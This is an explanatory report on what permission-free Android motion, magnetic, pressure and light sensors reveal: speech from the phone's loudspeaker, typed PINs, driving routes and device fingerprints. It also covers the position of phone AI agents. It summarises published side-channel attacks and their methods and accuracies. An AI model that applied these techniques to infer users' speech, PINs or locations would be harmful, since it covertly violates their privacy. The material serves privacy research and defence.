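# Permission-free phone sensors as a source of private inferences, and which of them an AI agent should be allowed to read

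## What can a phone app read without asking?

Smartphones have sensors that measure movement, magnetic fields, air pressure, light and how close objects are. Phones use them to rotate the screen and to show on a map which way the owner is facing. On Android, an app can read these sensors without asking the user, which makes them permission-free sensors. Since about 2011, researchers have studied what else can be inferred from the readings, and they have found that it includes typed digits, places and some speech. AI assistants run on the same phones and are designed to gather context about their users, so the question of which readings an app should get now applies to them too.

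The problem is clearest with sound. A user can deny an app access to the microphone, but the app can still read the accelerometer and gyroscope, which both respond to sound. In *Gyrophone*, Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly (2014) used a phone's gyroscope as a crude microphone and identified spoken digits from its readings more often than chance. A person listening to the same readings could not have understood the digits.

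### The sensors and their ordinary uses

Six permission-free sensors matter most here. The descriptions below follow Google's documentation for app developers.

| Sensor | What it measures | An ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer | Acceleration along three axes, including the pull of gravity | Noticing a shake or a tilt |
| Gyroscope | Speed of rotation around three axes | Noticing a spin or a turn |
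| Magnetometer | Magnetic field along three axes | Compass |
| Barometer | Air pressure | Showing the pressure in a navigation app |
| Light sensor | Brightness of the surroundings | Adjusting the screen |
| Proximity sensor | Distance between the screen and a nearby object | Noticing that the phone is at the user's ear |

The accelerometer and gyroscope are called the motion sensors. Most phones have an accelerometer and a magnetometer, and fewer have a barometer. The app receives each sensor's raw stream, a series of timestamped readings, and does its own analysis. Some papers use the term "zero-permission" instead of "permission-free", including *Motion Sensor-based Privacy Attack on Smartphones* (2019), which is about how the accelerometer responds to the phone's own loudspeaker.

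### Normal and runtime permissions

Android protects sensitive data with several levels of permission. Runtime permissions, such as those for location, contacts, the camera and the microphone, require the user's approval through a prompt. Normal permissions only have to be declared by the developer, and Android grants them when the user installs the app. Google's *Permissions on Android* reserves this level for access that presents "very little risk to the user's privacy". App stores list normal permissions on the app's page, but the user never sees a prompt for them.

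An Android app can take up to 200 motion-sensor readings a second without declaring a permission. Above that rate it must declare one, but Ji, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *From Profiling to Parameterization* that Android classes this permission as normal, so the user still sees no prompt. The magnetometer also required no declaration at the time of *MarcoPolo* (2026), a study that infers the type of place a phone is in from the magnetic field.

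Accounts from the time suggest that motion data was treated as harmless because it did not look private. In 2011 Cai and Chen, in *TouchLogger*, inferred typed digits from the way a phone moves under the finger. Their slides list microphones, cameras and GPS as privacy-sensitive sensors, but leave motion sensors as an open question for the audience. They assumed that users would have to approve access to motion data, and expected most people to have "no qualm" about it. The W3C, which sets web standards, was then drafting a way for web pages to read the accelerometer and gyroscope too. According to Michalevsky and colleagues, even the early limit on how fast an app could read the gyroscope was meant to save power, not to protect privacy.

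Accelerometer readings can reveal information about a phone's owner because the phone spends the day in the owner's hand and near their voice. It is understandable that apps can read the accelerometer without asking, since it measures only the phone's movement, while a microphone captures what people say and GPS captures where they are.

### Side channels

A side channel lets data that an app collects for one purpose reveal something else. Spreitzer, Moonsamy and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks*, divide it into a target, a channel that the target influences, and an observer. In their phone example, the target is what the user types on the touchscreen. Each touch pushes and tilts the phone, so the phone's acceleration is the channel, and an app that reads the accelerometer is the observer. The app uses the interface that Android offers to every developer,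 so Google has no bug to patch.

Typing and sound affect a phone's motion sensors in different ways, and the difference matters for any remedy. When a finger tilts the phone, the accelerometer measures real movement, as it is designed to, so a more accurate accelerometer would leak more. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of weaknesses in sensor hardware, calls a sensor's intended response "in-band" and its unintended ones "out-of-band", and classes the effect of sound on motion sensors as out-of-band. A better sensor, or a filter, could in principle remove the leak from sound and keep the sensor's function.

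A phone's accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs, and the chip estimates the phone's motion from how the mass moves. Bolton, Long and colleagues (2021) explain in *Touchtone leakage attacks via smartphone sensors* that vibrations from the air or a surface can move the mass even when they barely move the phone. The gyroscope also has a mass, which vibrates constantly and shifts sideways when the phone rotates, and sound can push it the same way. The phone's own loudspeaker has the most direct path to the sensors because it shakes the case and the circuit board that holds them.

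### Sampling rate and aliasing

A sensor takes separate readings, and its sampling rate is the number it takes per second, measured in hertz (Hz). By the Nyquist theorem, readings at 200 Hz accurately capture only vibrations below 100 Hz, half the sampling rate. Faster vibrations still affect the readings, but they show up at a false, lower frequency, an effect called aliasing.

Take a man whose voice has a pitch of 120 Hz. That is an ordinary value: *Glitch in Time* (2024) gives typical ranges of 85 to 180 Hz for men and 165 to 255 Hz for women. Between one reading and the next, a 120 Hz vibration completes 0.6 of a cycle. If the first reading catches it at its peak, with a value of 1, the next five readings are −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and 1. An 80 Hz vibration completes 0.4 of a cycle between readings. Starting from its peak, it gives −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and 1. The two sets are identical,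 so the 120 Hz voice shows up as an 80 Hz tone. In general, for a true frequency $f$ and a sampling rate $f_s$,

$$f_{\text{alias}} = |f - N f_s|$$

where $N$ is the whole number that makes the result smallest. Here $N$ is 1, and 120 − 200 gives 80 once the sign is dropped.

When Michalevsky and colleagues played a 280 Hz tone near a phone's gyroscope sampling at 200 Hz, a strong signal appeared at 80 Hz.

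The voice is distorted but not erased. If the speaker's pitch rises from 120 to 130 Hz, the false tone falls from 80 to 70 Hz, and a program trained on such readings can still use this reversed pattern. Some information is lost, because vibrations at 80, 120 and 280 Hz are all recorded as 80 Hz and can't be told apart afterward. Higher tones also had to be louder to register in the same experiments. The gyroscope picked up an 80 Hz tone at 57 decibels, which is quieter than normal conversation, but it picked up a 250 Hz tone only at 77 decibels, about the level of a loud conversation.

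Slowing the sensor down therefore protects less than it seems to. Bolton and colleagues tested it on touchtones, the beeps a phone plays for each number key, which are far above the range that motion sensors capture faithfully. A lower sampling rate removed more than 80% of the information available to every app, but their classifier still identified the key with over 95% accuracy on three of four phones. This was because the lower rate shifted the false tones in the readings without removing them. Filtering out fast vibrations before the system thins out the readings worked much better, cutting accuracy by about half.

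### How to read an accuracy figure

Published accuracies for these sensors run from under 10% to over 99%, and most of them cannot be compared directly.

How much an accuracy figure means depends on how many answers were possible. *Gyrophone* tested closed-set recognition, in which the program picks from a short list known in advance. The list had eleven words, the digits plus "oh", so random guessing would score about 9%. The program scored 65% for a single speaker whose voice it had already learned, which is a strong result by comparison. For speakers it had not learned, its best accuracy was 26%, or 17% when men and women were mixed.

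Open-vocabulary recognition does not choose from a fixed list, so guessing scores close to zero, and a low score can mean a more serious leak than a higher score when there is a list. The usual measure is word accuracy, which is one minus the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the true text. Ji and colleagues used the accelerometer to recognize speech played through the phone's own loudspeaker. On phones their program had not encountered in training, they reached 75% on spoken digits but 46% on words in sentences. The 46% also required full volume, a phone lying on a desk and a language model to clean up the text. At half volume, it fell to 11%.

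An attack can be much less accurate on a phone it wasn't trained on. Cai and Chen's program correctly identified 71.5% of 449 typed digits, but all the typing came from one person on one phone, and an attacker would rarely have recordings from the victim's own device. To see how much this matters, Ji and colleagues rebuilt an earlier accelerometer attack on spoken digits and tried it on six phones. It scored between 72% and 85% on the phone it was trained on and averaged 43% on the others. Each phone's case and loudspeaker alter the vibrations differently, and the program had partly learned the characteristics of its training phone.

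That drop doesn't always happen. Álvarez Casado, Rantahalvari and colleagues (2026), in *Handwritten Digit Leakage from Smartphone Motion Sensors Across Unseen Users*, used motion data to tell which of ten digits a person had drawn on the screen with a finger. Accuracy was about 58% for new people and about 59% for new people on new phone models, where chance is 10%. This may be because a finger stroke moves the whole phone, so the resonances of its case matter less than they do with sound. However, the researchers gave their program the start and end of each drawing, which a real attacker would have to work out.

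When a test uses a fixed order, a classifier can score highly by learning the order instead of the motion. The same study had this risk because every participant drew the digits in order, from 0 to 9. As a check, the researchers built a program that used only each recording's place in the session, with no motion data, and it scored 99.7%. They withheld that information from their real classifiers but admit that indirect traces of the order may remain.

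Accuracy is lower for a whole secret than for each digit in it. If errors were independent, a program that gets each digit right 58% of the time would get a whole four-digit code right about 11% of the time. That is poor for reading one particular person's code, but much better than a blind guess, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

### Three positions for a phone agent

A phone agent is an AI system that reads data and takes actions on a phone for the user. Even an agent with the least access, one installed as an ordinary app, can read the permission-free sensors, just as any game can. It can also read whatever the user grants it in permission prompts. Since Android 9, however, an app in the background stops receiving accelerometer and gyroscope readings unless it runs as a foreground service, which Android makes visible to the user.

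The user can also choose an agent as the phone's default assistant. Android handles this through roles, which Google's *Android roles* defines as names that carry certain permissions and privileges. To qualify for the assistant role, an app must either respond to requests for help, which come with information such as which app is on the screen, or run an always-on voice service. In a recent version of Android's programming interface (level 37), only the current default assistant can ask for the screen's context, and the request can still fail.

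Privileged parts of the operating system have the most access. Some roles are open only to preinstalled software, and only the manufacturer can assign many of them. Privileged software can also face extra restrictions. For example, a preinstalled service that analyses surrounding sound, such as one that recognises songs, is not allowed to hold the usual internet permission, and it can pass data to apps only when the user takes a direct action such as pressing a button.

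In practice, the line between these positions is partly commercial. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), almost no assistant except Google's own, Gemini, can act in other apps and understand the user's context. On 16 July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to open eleven such Android features to competing AI services, most of them by August 2027. Google may not limit that access to the default assistant, so any agent the user installs in the European Union could eventually read much of what Gemini reads, if the user consents.

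## How much speech can motion sensors pick up?

How much speech motion sensors pick up depends mostly on where the sound comes from. Researchers have tested four sources: the phone's own loudspeaker, the small speaker that a caller holds to the ear, a separate speaker on the same table, and a person talking nearby. The phone's own loudspeaker leaks far more speech than the others. In the studies below, nobody recovered words from a person talking in the room.

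### From the loudspeaker to the sensor

A loudspeaker makes sound by driving a thin diaphragm back and forth, which also shakes the phone's case and circuit board. The shaking moves the housing around the accelerometer's tiny mass, and the mass lags behind on its springs. As long as the vibration is slower than the mass's own natural frequency, the acceleration $a$ is roughly

$$a \approx \frac{k}{m}\,x$$

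where $x$ is how far the mass has shifted inside its housing, $m$ is the mass and $k$ is the stiffness of the springs. The loudspeaker's vibration therefore ends up in the same readings as the phone's ordinary movement.

Each stage of this path strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, and aliasing then folds the faster vibrations into the low range the sensor can record. In *Motion Sensor-based Privacy Attack on Smartphones*, an accelerometer taking only 250 readings a second responded strongly to tones from about 100 to 3,300 Hz. That range includes the pitch of a voice and many of the higher frequencies that distinguish vowels.

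The same researchers played speech from a phone's own loudspeaker, then from a second phone on the same table, at the same loudness and distance. The first phone's accelerometer responded up to four times as strongly when the speech came from its own loudspeaker.

A phone's accelerometer picks up much less sound through the air than from the phone's own loudspeaker. In *Learning-based Practical Smartphone Eavesdropping with Built-in Accelerometer* (2020), Ba, Zheng and colleagues compared the power in a phone's accelerometer readings with and without sound. A 200 Hz tone from the phone's loudspeaker raised the power about 500-fold at full volume and about 30-fold at a fifth of full volume. In a bar, a crowded bus station and a metro station, the surrounding noise changed the power by less than 5%.

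### A loudspeaker on the table and a voice in the air

Michalevsky and colleagues played speech from an external loudspeaker and analyzed readings from a phone's gyroscope. Besides recognizing digits, their program identified the speaker from a group of ten about half the time, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. Combining readings from two or more phones raised accuracy on digits from a known voice from 65% to 77%. They presented the gyroscope as a threat to any conversation held near a phone.

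Anand and Saxena (2018), in *Speechless*, disputed that. They learned from *Gyrophone*'s first author that the phone and loudspeaker had shared a surface, and that the team had not tested live speech. The loudspeaker also had a subwoofer, which boosts the low frequencies that shake a table. When Anand and Saxena repeated the experiment, the sensors responded when the phone and loudspeaker shared a surface but showed no apparent change when they did not. They concluded that the vibrations had probably traveled through the table rather than the air.

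The researchers then tried weaker sources. A laptop's built-in speakers produced a faint response in the accelerometer, but only when the laptop and the phone shared a surface. Phone speakers had no effect through the air. When several men and women talked close to a phone, the researchers found no noticeable effect. Texas A&M University's *Analyzing the Threat to Speech Privacy from Smartphone Motion Sensors*, a summary of the project, adds that this held for both normal and loud speech.

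This is the best direct evidence on live speech, and it rules out the simplest reading of *Gyrophone*, that any app with access to the gyroscope can listen to the room. In *Gyrophone*, the gyroscope registered an 80 Hz tone at 57 decibels, but if the table carried the sound, we can't use that figure to estimate how loudly a person would have to talk to be detected.

An earlier study used the accelerometer to detect wake phrases such as "Okay Google". Anand and Saxena say they confirmed with its first author that this test also used speech from a phone's speaker, though some later papers describe it as picking up the user's live voice.

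Their result has limits. They looked for changes in the readings but did not train a program to recognize words, and a trained program can sometimes use a signal too faint to notice on a graph. Their sensors also took at most 200 readings a second. But Ba and colleagues later tested faster sensors and reached the same conclusion about sound traveling through air. They played tones from 1,000 to 22,000 Hz at full volume on a second phone, placed 10 centimeters away on a separate table, and none of the three phones they tested showed a reproducible response.

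### The phone's own loudspeaker

Anand and Saxena concluded that the threat was limited to a loudspeaker sharing a surface with the phone, but they had not studied a loudspeaker in the same phone as the sensor. Two teams, one of which included Anand and Saxena, studied that case independently at about the same time.

On a speakerphone call, the loudspeaker plays the other person's voice, so an app reading the motion sensors on Alice's phone could pick up what Bob says to her, but not what she says to him. Nitesh Saxena confirmed to The Hacker News (2019) that the owner's voice and surrounding sounds are too weak to affect the sensors. The loudspeaker also plays voice messages, videos, spoken directions and voice assistants' replies. A 2023 attack called StealthyIMU targeted the assistants' replies.

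Anand and Saxena's team tested its Spearphone attack on three phones whose accelerometers delivered between 120 and 250 readings a second. It tested word recognition on the LG G3, which had the slowest accelerometer. On a list of 58 words spoken by one person, Spearphone achieved an F-measure of 0.81, compared with about 0.02 for guessing. F-measures range from 0 to 1 and fall when a program misses a word or reports it wrongly.

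Online workers had recorded the words in that test one at a time. They were told to find somewhere quiet, but some background noise remained. The score fell to 0.54 on 58 words cut from one person's YouTube interviews, and it was 0.31 on the same kind of word list spoken by Amazon's Alexa. The researchers attribute the first drop to background noise. For the second, they note that they chose their signal measurements to suit human voices.

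Ba and colleagues used a Samsung S8 that delivered 420 accelerometer readings a second. Their program recognized ten spoken digits with 78% accuracy. With the 26 letters added, accuracy was 55%, where chance is about 3%. The program was also 70% accurate at identifying which of 20 people was talking, where chance is 5%. At 200 readings a second, its accuracy on digits was still 64%.

Ba and colleagues compare their 78% with the 26% that *Gyrophone* reached on voices its program had not been trained on. This overstates the newer attack's advantage. They call their test independent of the user, but they divided the recordings at random into training and test sets, so the same 20 voices would have appeared in both. The 65% that *Gyrophone* scored on a known voice is a closer comparison. The newer attack is still more accurate, and its setting is far more realistic.

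A test with real phone calls gives a better idea of the practical threat. Ba and colleagues held 240 conversations with four volunteers, who in each one gave a random eight-digit password after the words "password is". The program located the word "password" in 85% to 92% of the calls, depending on how the phone was held. It identified 50% to 59% of the digits correctly, less than in the first test, partly because a phone line degrades the sound. It recovered the whole password in only a few conversations, but the correct digit was usually among its top three guesses, which would considerably narrow a search for the password.

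In another experiment, they trained a second program to turn the readings back into audio, up to a frequency of 1,500 Hz. It restored nearly all the vowels, but not consonants such as "s" and "f", whose energy is above 2,000 Hz.

### From single words to sentences

In a sentence, words run together, and each could be any of thousands. Zhang, Liu and Gowda (2022), in *I Spy You*, built what they believe was the first system to recognize continuous speech from a phone's motion sensors. It sampled the accelerometer and gyroscope together at 500 Hz on three phones. They tested it on 498 new sentences, spoken over Skype by 16 people whose voices were not used in training.

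The system, called iSpyU, got 53% of the words right when choosing from a dictionary of 9,950. A random guess would almost never be right, though this is not fully open-vocabulary recognition. The same approach scored 85% on ordinary audio. Most of the accuracy came from the accelerometer, which reached 47% alone, while the gyroscope alone reached 30%.

The transcripts behind the 53% average vary widely. In one example, "he only got mild fever" came out as "he finally got mild fever", which still reveals that someone was ill. In another, "I had the faith in me that climb mountains" became "I was a face in me but moved not in". Zhang and colleagues argue that a listener can follow a basic conversation at this level of accuracy by filling in words from context. That is plausible for the topic of a call but less convincing for a name, a date or a "not", because the wrong words in these transcripts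 often read as naturally as the right ones.

Cleaning up a transcript with a language model can make its errors harder to notice. In a 2026 study by Ji and colleagues, this cleanup raised the share of correct words from 38% to 46% but lowered the share of correct letters from 65.5% to 63.1%. The model produced fluent text by replacing or dropping garbled fragments, some of which contained correct letters.

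### The ear speaker

Most people don't take private calls on speakerphone. The ear speaker is much quieter. When a call played through it at full volume on the LG G3, Spearphone found no trace of speech in the accelerometer's readings.

Some newer phones have stereo sound, with a stronger speaker at the top that also serves as the ear speaker. *EarSpy* (Mahdad, Shi and colleagues, 2022), also co-authored by Saxena, tested two such phones, a OnePlus 7T sampling at 420 Hz and a OnePlus 9 at 520 Hz. The researchers played recordings of three people saying the ten digits while someone held the phone as if on a call. The best accuracy in identifying the digits was 56% on the OnePlus 7T and 42% on the OnePlus 9, compared with 10% by chance. An older model, the OnePlus 3T, showed almost no response to its ear speaker.

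Those accuracies count only the digits that the program detected. On the OnePlus 7T, it detected 788 of 1,500, so it correctly recognized about 30% of all the digits played. On the OnePlus 9, it recognized about 17%.

The order of the recordings is also a problem. Mahdad and colleagues played all the recordings of one class before moving on to the next, in a single session with a hand-held phone. A hand shifts slowly over such a session, so a classifier could have used its position to tell early digits from late ones. The researchers also report that filtering out changes below about 1 Hz removed a significant amount of useful information. Voices are far above that frequency. Some of the information may have been speech shifted to lower frequencies by aliasing, but it may also have come from the hand drifting. The researchers recorded everything in one session to avoid bias from movement,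 but the hand could still drift during that session. Repeating the experiment with the digits in random order would solve this problem.

### Moving to another phone

An attack usually loses accuracy on a phone it wasn't trained on, because each phone alters the vibrations in its own way. Ji and colleagues write this as

$$\ell_\theta = H_\theta(s) + \eta$$

where $s$ is the speech, $H_\theta$ is the effect of one phone's loudspeaker, case and sensor, $\eta$ is noise and $\ell_\theta$ is the resulting readings. A program trained on one phone only ever encounters one $H_\theta$, so it can't separate the phone's effect from the speech.

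A speech recognizer trained on one phone model can lose most of its accuracy on another. Ba and colleagues trained their digit recognizer on each of three phone models in turn. It scored 80% to 91% on the phone model it was trained on but only 12% to 23% on the others, where random guessing would score 10%. One reason is that the accelerometers in the Samsung S8 and the Huawei Mate 20 responded mainly along the axis that runs through the screen, while in the Oppo R17 all three axes responded about equally. A recognizer trained on all three phone models did well on each of them, so the obstacle was a lack of varied recordings.

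Collecting those recordings takes time. Zhang and colleagues reduced the work by converting a large collection of ordinary speech into simulated sensor readings. Trained on these alone, their system got only 5% of words right on real phones, and it needed real recordings to reach 53%. Once the system worked on one phone, they could adapt it to another with about five hours of recordings. An attacker could make those recordings on a phone of the same model as the victim's, so the need for them slows the attack but doesn't prevent it.

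Ji and colleagues trained a recognizer without real sensor recordings. They wrote a physical model of the path from loudspeaker to sensor and randomly varied its properties within plausible limits to simulate a wide range of phones. They then passed ordinary speech through these simulated phones and trained the recognizer on the results. Because the same words passed through many different phones, the recognizer had to rely on features of speech that survive on any phone.

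This almost eliminated the loss on digits. They averaged 75% on six unfamiliar phones, close to the 76% that their rebuilt version of the attack by Ba and colleagues scored on the phones it had been trained on. On a list of 58 keywords, they reached 62%, while their rebuilt version of iSpyU scored 33% to 39% on phones it had not been adapted to.

Ji and colleagues also did better on sentences, scoring 46%, than the rebuilt iSpyU, which averaged 24% on other phones and 33% on its own. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the 46% includes a clean-up by GPT-5.4, but their score without it, 38%, is still higher than both iSpyU scores.

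Word accuracy still varied by phone, from 24% on a Pixel 9 to 68% on a Mi 11 Youth. Sampling rate explains only part of the difference. A Samsung S24 Ultra and a Vivo X200 both delivered about 460 readings a second, but accuracy was 57% on the Samsung and 37% on the Vivo. The Vivo's readings had little energy in some frequency bands, and better training can't recover speech that never reached the sensor. Ji and colleagues tested the phones in favorable conditions, playing audiobook recordings in an echo-free chamber.

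### What holds in each setting

The table gives the main word-recognition result from each study that attempted it. The accuracy for sentences is the share of words recognized correctly.

| Study | Source of sound | Sensor and sampling rate | Task and chance level | Phones and voices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michalevsky and colleagues | External loudspeaker on the same surface | Gyroscope, 200 Hz | 11 digit words, 9% | 10 voices | 65% for a known voice, up to 26% for others |
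| *Motion Sensor-based Privacy Attack on Smartphones* | Phone's own loudspeaker | Accelerometer, 120 Hz | 58 words, 2% | 1 phone, 1 voice | 0.81 (F-measure) |
| Ba and colleagues | Phone's own loudspeaker | Accelerometer, 420 Hz | 10 digits, 10% | 1 phone, 20 voices | 78% |
| Mahdad and colleagues | Ear speaker | Accelerometer, 420 and 520 Hz | 10 digits, 10% | 2 phones, 3 voices | 56% and 42% of detected digits |
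| Zhang and colleagues | Phone's own loudspeaker | Accelerometer and gyroscope, 500 Hz | Sentences, near zero | 3 phones, 16 new voices | 53% |
| Ji and colleagues | Phone's own loudspeaker | Accelerometer, 404 to 502 Hz | Sentences, near zero | 6 unfamiliar phones, 20 new voices | 46% |

Motion sensors' ability to pick up speech from a phone's own loudspeaker is well established, with four teams finding it on a total of 15 phone models. They can also pick up speech from an external speaker on the same table, but the evidence for recognizing words comes from a powerful speaker. The one study that found a leak from the ear speaker has a serious design flaw, so the risk on newer phones is unresolved. The direct test of live speech through the air found no effect on the sensors. Headphones should be safer than any speaker in the phone because they barely shake it, but neither Ba and colleagues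 nor Ji and colleagues tested them.

Even when the speech comes from the phone's own loudspeaker, accuracy depends heavily on volume. When Ji and colleagues halved the volume, their accuracy on sentences fell from 46% to 11%. In the Spearphone team's test on a Samsung Note 4, the score for identifying which of ten people was saying digits fell from 0.94 at full volume to 0.70 at 80% and 0.45 at 75%. Zhang and colleagues report a more gradual decline between full and half volume. They also point out that people tend to turn the volume up on video calls, and the leak is greatest at high volume.

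The surface matters less. A hand or a soft couch absorbs some of the vibration, but the strongest path runs inside the phone, and Ji and colleagues still got 41.5% of words right with the phone in someone's hand. The effect is larger on some models, such as the Samsung Galaxy S6, where the Spearphone team's score for identifying who was saying digits fell from 0.69 on a table to 0.33 in the hand. The team suggests that this phone's weaker loudspeaker may be the cause.

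Walking makes little difference to how much speech motion sensors can pick up. Body movements are mostly below 80 Hz, which is lower than the pitch of an adult voice, so a filter can remove them without losing much speech. In the phone calls that Ba and colleagues recorded, accuracy at recognizing digits was 51% when the person holding the phone was sitting and 50% when they were walking. Accuracy fell far more when the phone was used in a setting missing from the training data. A program trained only on phones lying on a table scored 78% there and 17% on a phone in the hand. Training it on both settings brought both scores above 60%.

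## What else do permission-free sensors reveal?

Motion sensors pick up typing, walking and driving far more strongly than speech. Researchers have used the readings to infer what people type, where they go and which phone they carry. The magnetometer also responds to the phone's own electronics, so it can reveal which app or website is open.

### Typed input

A tap tilts a hand-held phone in a direction that depends on where the finger landed, so a program that knows the keyboard's layout can work out the likely key. The results in *TouchLogger* fit this explanation. The program did best on the corner keys 1 and 9, which it identified correctly 86% and 81% of the time. Nine of its 12 most common confusions were between keys in the same column.

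TouchLogger was tested on a single user, and in 2012 several teams ran harder tests. In *ACCessory*, Owusu, Han and colleagues (2012) moved from digits to six-character passwords, which they report extracting from accelerometer readings in "as few as 4.5 trials (median)". That sounds like a best case.

Cai and Chen, in *On the Practicality of Motion Based Keystroke Inference Attack* (2012), had 21 students type 47,814 characters on two phones and two tablets while holding the device. A program trained on a student's own typing identified that student's letters from gyroscope data 30% to 33% of the time, against 4% by chance. For digits, accuracy averaged 55%, and was 49% on a phone, against 10% by chance. Accuracy was higher on tablets, probably because of their size. When the program was trained on one student and tested on the others, its accuracy on letters fell to 12%.

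The wrong answers were usually close to the right key. About 90% of the time, the correct digit was in a group of three neighboring keys. If errors on the four digits of a PIN are independent, trying every combination of three candidates per digit takes $3^4 = 81$ guesses and succeeds with probability

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

compared with 0.008 for 81 random guesses. A locked phone would not allow that many. At the time, Android permitted 20 failed attempts and the iPhone 10, according to Aviv, Sapp and colleagues (2012), in *Practicality of Accelerometer Side Channels on Smartphones*.

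Aviv's team used only the accelerometer, on phones that delivered about 25 to 62 readings a second. Twelve people entered 50 PINs, and another 12 drew 50 unlock patterns, in which the user joins dots on a grid. Each person entered all 50 five times while sitting and once while walking. When people were sitting, the team's program picked the right PIN from the list of 50 on its first guess 18% of the time and the right pattern 40% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Within five guesses, it found the right PIN 43% of the time and the right pattern 73% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

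When people were walking, the program's success rate within five guesses fell to 20% for PINs and 40% for patterns. It had been trained only on data from people sitting. Training it on walking data might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the researchers had too few recordings to find out.

When the program was tested on a phone it hadn't trained on, its accuracy fell considerably for patterns but only a little for PINs. When it was tested on patterns from people it hadn't trained on, it did barely better than chance for some of them and as well for others as if it had trained on them. For PINs, training on the other 11 people worked about as well as training on the person's own entries, perhaps because 11 people supplied many more examples of each PIN.

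Aviv and colleagues estimate that first-guess accuracy would drop below 3% if the program had to choose among all 10,000 four-digit PINs instead of 50. Even that accuracy would require recording each PIN five times, for a total of 50,000 entries.

Without such a collection, an attacker would have to piece the PIN together from shorter sequences. When the researchers tried this, they found the right PIN within 20 guesses 40% of the time for a seated person whose typing the program had learned. The method almost always failed for people whose typing it had not learned and for anyone walking. Even 40% is probably too high for a real attack, because the program had learned which digits tend to follow which from a set of only 50 PINs and was given the exact time of each touch.

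Web pages can collect the same kind of data. *Stealing PINs via Mobile Sensors* (2016) describes an attack on whole four-digit PINs from a page open in the phone's browser, even though browsers provide fewer sensor readings per second than apps get.

*There Goes Your PIN* (Berend, Jungk and Bhasin, 2019) combined data from several permission-free sensors to guess any of the 10,000 possible PINs. The light sensor helps because a right thumb reaching for the 1 blocks more light than one pressing the 9, as Bhasin explained in *Study finds that hackers could guess your phone PIN using its sensor data* (2017). The 2019 paper's abstract, which Sophos quotes, reports a success rate of up to 83.7% within 20 tries, compared with 0.2% by chance. That figure is for a "single user setting", and the training data came from three people.

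It is unclear how much accuracy an attacker loses without recordings of the victim. *Machine Learning for PIN Side Channel Attacks Based on Smartphone Motion Sensors* calls motion data "highly user-dependent", and the drop to 12% in Cai and Chen's study supports that. But Cai and Chen trained their program on one student at a time, so it couldn't learn which features of a tap are common to everyone. The handwriting attack by Álvarez Casado and colleagues worked on people it hadn't been trained on, but drawing a digit moves the phone for longer than a tap does, so the two results are compatible.

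### Place

In principle, an accelerometer could track a phone without any other information. Adding up acceleration over time gives speed, and adding up speed gives distance. The errors add up too. If the sensor reads too high by a constant $b$, the error in distance after time $t$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts a position calculated from the readings off by 18 meters after one minute and 1.8 kilometers after ten. Researchers therefore compare the readings with existing data, such as a map or readings from an earlier trip.

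Nawaz and Mascolo (2014), in *Mining Users' Significant Driving Routes with Low-power Sensors*, recognized routes by comparing them with recordings of earlier trips. To save battery power, they used the gyroscope, which records a route's characteristic sequence of turns as changes in rotation speed. Their program stretches or compresses one recording in time to fit another, so a traffic jam doesn't prevent a match. It worked wherever the phone lay in the vehicle and despite small detours, and it recognized routes about as well as GPS did.

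The method recognizes a repeated trip but doesn't show where the driver went. An app could learn that someone makes the same trip every weekday morning and skipped it on Thursday. To work out which streets the driver took, it would need a road map or one trip with a known location.

Air pressure can also help match a route to a map. Near sea level, pressure falls by about 12 pascals for each meter of height, so a barometer roughly records the hills along a route. *PinMe* (2018) combined air pressure and other data on the phone with public information such as elevation maps. It required neither the user's starting point nor earlier recordings of the possible routes. However, it also used non-sensor data, so its results overstate what the sensors alone reveal.

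Steel and wiring inside buildings distort the Earth's magnetic field differently from place to place. According to *MarcoPolo*, earlier attacks relied on a map of each target location, made by recording sensor readings at known coordinates. Mapping even one building this way takes a lot of work. MarcoPolo infers only the type of place, and the paper suggests that marketing and verification apps could use this as a less invasive substitute for location. The type of place is less precise, but if an app could recognize a clinic, it would still reveal something private about the user, even without an address.

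### Telling phones and people apart

No two motion sensors come out of the factory exactly alike. Some manufacturers measure each sensor's errors and store corrections in the phone, which then applies them to every reading. Zhang, Beresford and Sheret (2019), in *SENSORID*, showed that an app could recover those corrections from the readings and use them to recognize the phone. In simplified form, a reading is

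$$O = G(A + B)$$

where $A$ is the sensor's raw output, $B$ is a constant offset and $G$ is a table of corrections for that phone. The raw output is always a whole number, so the corrected readings move in small steps, and the size of the steps depends on $G$.

The researchers collected data from 870 Apple devices. They could compute a fingerprint from fewer than 100 readings, taken in less than a second, and it survived a factory reset. They estimate that the iPhone 6S fingerprint carried 67 bits of information, enough for about $10^{20}$ different values. They extrapolated this from 127 phones, but even a large error would leave far more values than there are phones. A website could get only about 42 bits, according to the team's own account, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Calibration Fingerprint Attacks for Smartphones* (2019).

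Earlier attempts trained programs directly on the sensors' errors and got much weaker results. In one test of 85 iPhone 6 phones held in the hand, only 60% produced a unique fingerprint, which corresponds to about 13 bits.

Better sensors made this leak worse. In *Factory Calibration Fingerprinting of Sensors*, the same team examined 146 Android models from 11 manufacturers and could fingerprint only Google's Pixel phones, from the Pixel 2 onward. Calibrating each sensor fully is expensive, and makers of cheaper phones often skip it.

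Apple responded in iOS 12.2 by adding random noise to the readings, and Google began rounding them in Android 11. Apple's noise was slightly too narrow to hide the steps completely. Zhang, Beresford and Sheret still recovered the exact fingerprint on the two iPhones they tried, but they needed 50,000 readings from a phone lying still for more than four minutes. They consider Apple's fix sufficient against most attackers.

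A calibration fingerprint identifies a handset, so it can't be used to recognize the owner on a new phone. A person's gait, or way of walking, would carry over. Stride length and rhythm affect the accelerometer's readings, and the review *Privacy Implications of Accelerometer Data* by Kröger, Raschke and Bhuiyan (2019) lists identification by movement patterns among the possible inferences. Clothing, shoes, injuries and the pocket that holds the phone also affect those readings, so a convincing test would have to show that the program can recognize people on different days, among strangers it had not been trained on.

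### Body and habits

Motion sensors are commonly used to recognize activity, for example in pedometers. Cai and Chen cite research that used motion data to follow dancers, recognize steps in food preparation and study patients. They explain that such activity is easier to recognize than typing because a gesture or a walk is deliberately controlled and lasts longer than a keystroke, which moves the phone for about 200 milliseconds. However, much of that research used custom-built devices or game controllers, so its accuracy may not carry over to a phone in a bag.

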